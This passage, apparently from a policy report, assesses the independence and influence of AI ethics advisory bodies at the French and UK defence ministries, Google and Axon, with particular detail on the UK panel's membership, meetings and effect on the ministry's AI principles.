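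In 2021 the committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, as SDQuébec's *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021) reported. One might expect such a committee to approve whatever the generals wanted, but it argued that these weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitution, give no assurance of respect for IHL, and violate military ethics. An officer might well be the first to raise the points about command and military ethics, so the members' careers may have shaped their reasons more than their conclusion. France bans such weapons, but the ban is weak evidence of the committee's influence because a minister who already opposed them would have banned them without it.

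The committee's later opinion on military AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, gives two dates for the 2021 opinion, 6 January and 29 April. If the members finished it on the earlier date, the ministry took almost four months to release it. The minister requested the AI opinion, and it was unlikely to embarrass him. It states that France could not "at any price" keep its forces away from AI research needed for its sovereignty, and that commanders should be able to vary how much a system automates. It also states that responsibility always remains with people.

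The ethics committee has had some public scrutiny. Its chair, Bernard Pêcheur, formerly a senior member of France's highest administrative court, discussed its opinion on space defence with the National Assembly's defence committee in June 2023, at a hearing open to the press, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2023). The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025) shows that he was still chair when he appeared before the defence committee again in December 2025. The ethics committee's current three-year terms began in March 2023, so they should have ended in 2026, but it is unclear whether the minister has appointed new members.

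### The boards at Google and Axon

Google announced its AI ethics council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members and promised four meetings that year, starting in April, so the council probably never met. According to TIME, one person declined the invitation within a week, and Google staff petitioned against another, the head of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands signed the petition, which objected to her comments about trans people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. A report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* adds that the choice of a drone company's chief executive reopened a dispute among staff over military AI.

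Axon, which makes Taser stun guns for police, had a much stronger board. The Policing Project, an outside group, provided the board's staff and drafted its reports. Schuett and colleagues report that members received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each board meeting they attended, and travel expenses. A member who attended both official meetings in a year would earn $15,000, a welcome sum but one small enough to give up fairly easily.

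In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), the members wrote that they believed they had influenced Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Membership also let them see products that Axon was only considering and warn the public and lawmakers. This supports the case for insiders, since outside critics would have learned of those plans later or not at all.

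In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, for police to use only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead, and began writing a public report. On 2 June, shortly after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. It had promised to consult the board but did not, and it ignored the members' pleas to hold back.

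Rick Smith, the chief executive, defended the announcement. He thought the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Nine board members resigned on 6 June. The same day, Smith said Axon was "pausing work" on the drone, as reported in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at 11, although the earlier vote implies at least 12.

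Later that year, Axon created an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council to comment on a limited number of products. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company has also bought a military drone maker.

### Which tests predicted what happened

Five bodies are too few to show which tests work in general, and warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. Control over appointments did not separate the bodies that lasted from those that ended, because the client chose the first members in all four documented cases. This control helps explain how Google and the Pentagon could end their boards so quickly, but the French minister has it too, and that committee was still at work after almost six years. Its survival does not prove that it is independent, since a minister has little reason to abolish a committee that cannot discuss operations and needs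 permission to publish.

The tests of power worked better. Axon's board could dissent and publish, and its members had repeatedly warned the company against constant surveillance. But the board was purely advisory, and its account gives no sign that Axon faced a penalty for breaking its promise to consult it. The members also knew that Axon had rejected their advice before. A binding contract would have helped only somewhat, because Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores one is liability. The resignations changed Axon's course, at least for a while, after the vote had failed to, but members can resign only once.

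The test of past influence was misleading for the Defense Innovation Board. The board would have passed easily in 2020, but six years later a different defense secretary left its principles out of his AI strategy. A new minister may give little weight to advice that a predecessor accepted, so an outsider should repeat this test whenever the leadership changes.

None of the nine tests fully predicted the collapse of Google's council. Checking members' ties would have identified the drone executive, but the larger protest was about another member's views. Critics were asking who deserved a say in Google's decisions, a separate question from whether members were free to disagree with Google.

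## The UK defence ministry's AI ethics panel, assessed

The UK Ministry of Defence has released enough about its AI Ethics Advisory Panel for an outsider to apply all nine tests of independence and power. The ministry set up the panel in 2021 to advise on the ethics of military AI, from office software to weapons. Officials ran the panel and chose its members, who still criticised the ministry and won some modest changes. According to a campaign group, the ministry replaced the panel in 2026.

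### From private advice to public minutes

The ministry consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organisations before the panel first met, on 1 March 2021. Stephen Lovegrove, then the ministry's most senior civil servant, chaired the meeting. The minutes, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), describe the panel as "a permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny". Its first task was to comment on draft ethical principles for military AI. The ministry published the final principles in June 2022 in a policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper listed the panel's members and credited them with helping, but the ministry did not publish what they had said.

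In spring 2023, panel member Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) quotes the exchange. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether the ministry funded any of the academics on the panel, and complained that he could find no record of the advice they had given. Taddeo called these "very good questions, which the MoD should address". She supported the panel as a first step, but said that in 90-minute meetings "we did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She wanted a further body with "a stick", able to veto or review operations.

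That August the same campaign group obtained the panel's terms of reference and the minutes of its first five meetings under the Freedom of Information Act, and put them online. In *Military AI* (2023), Drone Wars UK complained that ethical guidance for staff was moving at "a snail's pace" while work on the AI systems themselves advanced rapidly. It blamed the ministry and thought the panel's members were keen to do more.

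Less than a month later, officials told the panel they wanted to publish its minutes, according to the ministry's minutes of September 2023. The Lords committee had also called for more transparency about the panel's advice. In a letter published in November, the ministry replied that transparency and challenge were central to its approach and that it was exploring options, including an annual transparency report. The committee's final report followed in December, with the overall message "proceed with caution". According to the ministry's minutes of January 2024, this mirrored the ministry's own approach.

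The ministry had published the panel's old minutes by May 2024. Taddeo had told the Lords that members raised transparency "whenever we meet", so they had apparently been asking for it for two years. The ministry acted only once a parliamentary committee and a campaign group were asking too, which suggests that outside pressure made the difference but doesn't prove it.

### The nine tests applied

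| Test | Evidence | Reassuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Members join by the ministry's invitation, with no fixed term and no protection against removal | No |
| Chair | A senior ministry official led every meeting | No |
| Money and secretariat | The ministry's AI policy unit is the secretariat, and the terms of reference don't mention pay or a budget | No on the secretariat, unknown on money |
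| Members' ties | One works for BAE Systems and two have had research or contracts from the ministry's laboratory. Officials had not compiled members' interests by May 2024 | No |
| Agenda | Officials circulate the agenda and papers, but members may suggest topics | Partly |
| Access to information | Members see drafts and briefings but cannot demand documents | Partly |
| Publication | The ministry publishes minutes, with passages removed from the first five sets. Members may not disclose discussions themselves | Partly |
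| Duty to reply | None, though officials often report back at the next meeting | No |
| Effect on decisions | Changes to the wording of the principles, and more use of case studies | Partly |

Most of the evidence on the panel's form comes from its terms of reference, which the Ministry of Defence has since published. Under these terms, the panel is not a formal board and has no power to make decisions. The chair is responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics, so members' criticism reaches a minister through an official.

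That official was sometimes responsible for the work under scrutiny. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, chaired the panel from September 2023 until early 2025. He told the Lords committee that he had "overall responsibility to Ministers" for implementing the defence AI strategy, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also chaired the group driving the strategy forward. An official in that position can act quickly on criticism, but he also has a reason to prefer criticism that doesn't slow his programme.

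Drone Wars UK took it as a sign of waning commitment that more junior officials had begun chairing the meetings. The complaint was fair in August 2023, since a director general had chaired the April meeting, but Lincoln's arrival in September resolved it for a while.

### Who sat on the panel

The membership list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) has nine outside members and six officials, including the chair. Ten outsiders and five officials attended the first meeting. One of the nine listed outside members, Merel Ekelhof, worked on exchange at the US Department of Defense and attended in a personal capacity, so the outside majority was smaller than it appears. In January 2024, only five outsiders attended, along with five officials as members or stand-ins and three more in support. The ministry's minutes of February 2025 list eight outside members, a guest speaker and ten officials, some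 of them observers, at the tenth meeting. The minutes record no votes, so the balance mainly affected who got to speak in the two-hour meetings.

The outsiders had different outlooks. Nick Colosimo is an engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company. Richard Moyes runs Article 36, a campaign group that is named after the treaty article on weapons reviews and wants new international law on autonomous weapons. His invitation suggests that the ministry wanted more than agreement, and he was still attending in December 2025.

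The academics' ties to the ministry answer Lord Browne's question. Taddeo held an ethics fellowship linked to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, and in April 2023 she presented Dstl-commissioned research to the panel. In 2024 a team led by David Whetham of King's College London won a competitive Dstl contract to develop an AI ethics training tool, a set of cards with questions for developers. The ministry's minutes of September 2024 record that he presented the tool to the panel, which then discussed it, but not whether he left for any of that discussion.

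None of this shows that either academic softened their advice. Taddeo was the member who told Parliament that the panel was not enough. But readers of the minutes should be able to see such ties, and the ministry promised in the terms of reference to publish members' conflicts of interest. More than three years after the first meeting, officials were still planning to "reach out to compile these", according to the ministry's minutes of May 2024. The later minutes don't mention the subject again.

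The panel's members were partly responsible for it staying informal. When they discussed its future in July 2022, they broadly preferred to remain a "community of expertise". One reason given in the ministry's minutes from that month is that formal policy-making powers would require members to declare interests in companies they were associated with. This is a strange reason, because the terms of reference already expected members to disclose conflicts before taking part in any meeting.

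### Eleven meetings in almost five years

At the first meeting, officials said the panel would meet frequently to begin with and then every quarter. It did not keep to this:

| Meeting | Months since the last one | Outside members present | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | – | 10 | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | 1 | 8 | Revised principles |
| 7 October 2021 | 6 | 8 | Putting the principles into practice |
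| 5 July 2022 | 9 | 8 | The new AI strategy, and the panel's future |
| 19 April 2023 | 9 | 6 | A method for interpreting the principles |
| 15 September 2023 | 5 | 7 | Case studies of three AI projects |
| 25 January 2024 | 4 | 5 | A drone to help medics assess the wounded |
| 24 May 2024 | 4 | 5 | A new directive on AI, and urgent purchases |
| 26 September 2024 | 4 | 7 | Training cards and a risk toolkit |
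| 19 February 2025 | 5 | 8 | AI agents |
| 3 December 2025 | 9 | 6 | Revising AI policy, and AI in targeting |

The panel had held 11 meetings by December 2025, compared with the 20 that a quarterly cycle would have produced. If each lasted two hours, members spent about 22 hours in session over almost five years, although they also commented on drafts between meetings. The ministry did not follow its stated plan, but it complied with the terms of reference, which set a maximum of one formal meeting a quarter and no minimum.

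At the eleventh meeting, the panel's members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The ministry had not yet decided who would chair the panel in future.

### What the advice changed

The best evidence of influence comes from comparing the draft principles of March 2021 with the final ones, as listed in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules:

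| Draft principle | What members said at the first meeting | Final principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Moyes and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, who runs an analytics company, called it unclear and said it overlapped with IHL | Human centricity |
| Accountability | Taddeo said it should not be confused with responsibility, and that moral responsibility should underpin it | Responsibility |
| Explainability and understanding | Moyes wanted more detail on the level each use would need | Understanding |
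| Bias and harm mitigation | Ekelhof suggested "equitable and safe", and Moyes found the idea of harm too narrow | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Reliability | Jaya-Ratnam wanted to keep trust out of it, because trust is hard to measure | Reliability |

The ministry renamed three of the five principles, two of them in line with what panel members had said. Those changes may reflect the panel's influence, though officials had raised some of the same doubts themselves. For example, they had asked the panel whether the language of the humanity principle differed enough from IHL and whether "explainability" or "understanding" set the higher standard. The ministry's minutes of October 2021 describe the result of the panel's later written comments as "minor wording changes".

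One failed request matters more for weapons. Moyes and Ekelhof both wanted human control to be separate from accountability, and Ekelhof thought it should have its own principle. The next draft still included human control in the second principle, according to the ministry's minutes of 26 March 2021, and none of the final five principles is named after it. Ekelhof gave a possible reason, that control may not be a relevant idea for most military software other than weapons.

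Members had more success with practical requests. The ministry published their names when they asked. They also wanted advice to be based on real projects, so officials held workshops with three project teams and, according to the January 2024 minutes, began a collection of case studies on the panel's recommendation. The three projects dealt with surveillance, command and control, and predicting where personnel would be redeployed. None was a weapon that chooses its own targets, and the readable parts of the minutes contain no sign that members ever saw a weapon's test results.

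The panel had less say over JSP 936, the ministry's main binding directive on AI. It requires every team that develops or uses AI to assess the ethical risks, and high-risk projects need more senior approval. When the panel discussed the directive in May 2024, the ministry had already issued the first part internally, and officials asked for advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text". Members may have commented on earlier versions, since they were shown a draft policy in April 2023, but the ministry has blacked out the draft's title and most of the discussion.

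The same May meeting considered how to buy AI quickly in a war. One participant argued that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. Two years later the ministry had a £100 million taskforce to speed up military AI, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). The ministry may still be following the participant's advice if the exemptions cover only accounting and contracts, but it has ignored that advice if they extend to testing.

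### Recorded disagreement over autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons were never the main subject of a meeting. The panel covered all military AI, and at the first meeting Ekelhof urged the ministry to explain this so that autonomous weapons would not dominate the debate. Still, the subject kept returning:

- In October 2021, officials agreed to review what the forthcoming policy paper would contain on autonomous weapons. The minutes don't explain what prompted this, and a redacted passage comes just before it.
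- In July 2022, one member called the British position at the Geneva talks cautious "and thus not world leading". Moyes argued that Britain could gain influence by leading on norms, and that industry would gain certainty.
- In September 2023, the talks came up only under "any other business".
- In September 2024, Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at Portsmouth, proposed a session on public perceptions of autonomous weapons and human dignity. It appears on neither of the next two agendas.
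- In December 2025, members called it a "missed opportunity" that the government's 2025 defence review did not sufficiently recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping law and norms on military AI.

This is polite criticism of government policy, and the ministry published it. The readable text doesn't show the panel advising for or against autonomous weapons as such. France's committee did take a position in 2021, even though most of its members had ties to the French defence ministry. One likely reason for the difference is that the French committee writes formal opinions, while the British panel comments on drafts and presentations, so its members don't have to agree on a conclusion.

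Members also disagreed with each other. At the first meeting, Colosimo argued that where there is a compelling need to automate, reducing errors and harms is the most ethical approach. Moyes warned the ministry against assuming that lower ethical standards bring a military advantage. In 2022 Whetham said that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK responded that principles are pointless if they never obstruct unethical conduct. Whetham may only have meant that developers will avoid rules they resent, which is true, but the campaign group is right that some projects ought to be stopped.

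The later minutes are less useful for tracing such differences, although they have no visible redactions. The early ones name speakers but have passages blacked out, including most of the discussion in the ministry's minutes of April 2023. From September 2023 the minutes mostly list points without saying who made them, so a reader can't tell whether a remark about the risks of *not* using AI came from a professor, an arms company or a general. Lee suggested in April 2023 that any annual report should include "challenging voices", because this would make it more credible even if it looked less uniform. Officials were still considering a report in January 2024, and the later minutes don't mention one.

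### The ministry's case

The ministry can reply that many of these tests judge the panel on a job it was never given. The government's data ethics centre helped to create the panel to provide "external advice and scrutiny", according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still described its purpose as advice, scrutiny and challenge. Lawyers review new weapons, senior officers are responsible for the risks, and ministers answer to Parliament. A panel with a veto would blur those responsibilities, and its members would have to answer for weapons they had examined only briefly.

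Some members shared this view. Lee stressed that members should not be held accountable for the department's actions, and the chair endorsed the role of "independent, critical friend". The July 2022 minutes record independence as a reason to stay informal. A campaigner like Moyes also probably could not have stayed on a body that approved weapons.

This is a good defence of the panel's lack of power. It doesn't explain why the panel needed an official in the chair, or why members' interests went unpublished, because neither has anything to do with a veto. It also leaves a gap that Taddeo identified, and she later presented a possible method for an ethics board with greater decision-making powers, which could decide how much ethical risk to tolerate in each use of AI. In January 2024 officials said they were "considering the learnings", but the later minutes don't mention such a board.

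### A civilian panel with an outside chair

A purely advisory panel can have an independent chair. The Government Digital Service, the part of the British government that runs online public services, has such a panel on responsible AI, chaired by Jeni Tennison, who heads the campaign group Connected by Data. The service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists 14 other outside members, including people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group and the parenting website Mumsnet. Gopal Ramchurn, an AI professor at Southampton, has sat on both this panel and the defence ministry's.

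At its first meeting, on 2 March 2026, the civilian panel agreed its own initial priorities with a minister present. That gives members more direct access than the defence panel had, where advice went through the chair. But the civilian panel has no more power over decisions, because the Government Digital Service also calls it an "informal stakeholder group" that is advisory only. By May 2026 it had published no minutes, whereas the defence panel had a record of eleven meetings. Its future is also uncertain, because the government disbanded its parent department in July (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

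Secrecy is a harder problem for a defence panel, but the ministry has solved it for another group of advisers. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science Expert Committee (DSEC)* describes up to 11 independent advisers, all with security clearance. The ethics panel's terms of reference don't mention clearance.

### The reported replacement

In autumn 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the ministry had replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", adding that experts were apparently "being preferred to ethics". The claim rests on that one sentence. No official announcement, terms of reference or list of members has come to light, and in August the Ministry of Defence page still described the ethics panel as active. Drone Wars UK has followed the panel closely for years and is probably right about the replacement, but the new name alone doesn't show that the ministry has stopped considering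 ethics.

The ministry was reorganising its advisory bodies at the time. It announced on 23 April 2026, in *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (UK Parliament, 2026), that it had reclassified two of them, on medical compensation and nuclear research, as "departmental expert committees". Both kept their remit, secretariat and members. The ministry had closed another, on the medical effects of less lethal weapons, because it "no longer required advice" from that body. Langford's *UK confirms closure of less lethal weapons advisory body* reports that a body set up by the Home Office now gives that advice. The ministry's statement doesn't mention the AI ethics panel.

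Formal status did not stop the committee on less lethal weapons from being closed, but it meant that Parliament was told about the closure and the reason for it. The ethics panel was never a formal body. Its members had chosen informality in 2022 to protect their independence, but this also made them easy to drop, because the ministry could replace the panel without telling anyone.

The timing matters because British policy may be shifting. Drone Wars UK cites a *Financial Times* headline from the summer of 2026 reporting that the military was considering allowing lethal strikes without human approval. If outside advisers have commented on that idea, nobody outside the ministry can tell who they are or what they said. On the available evidence, the new group would rate "unknown" on each of the nine tests.
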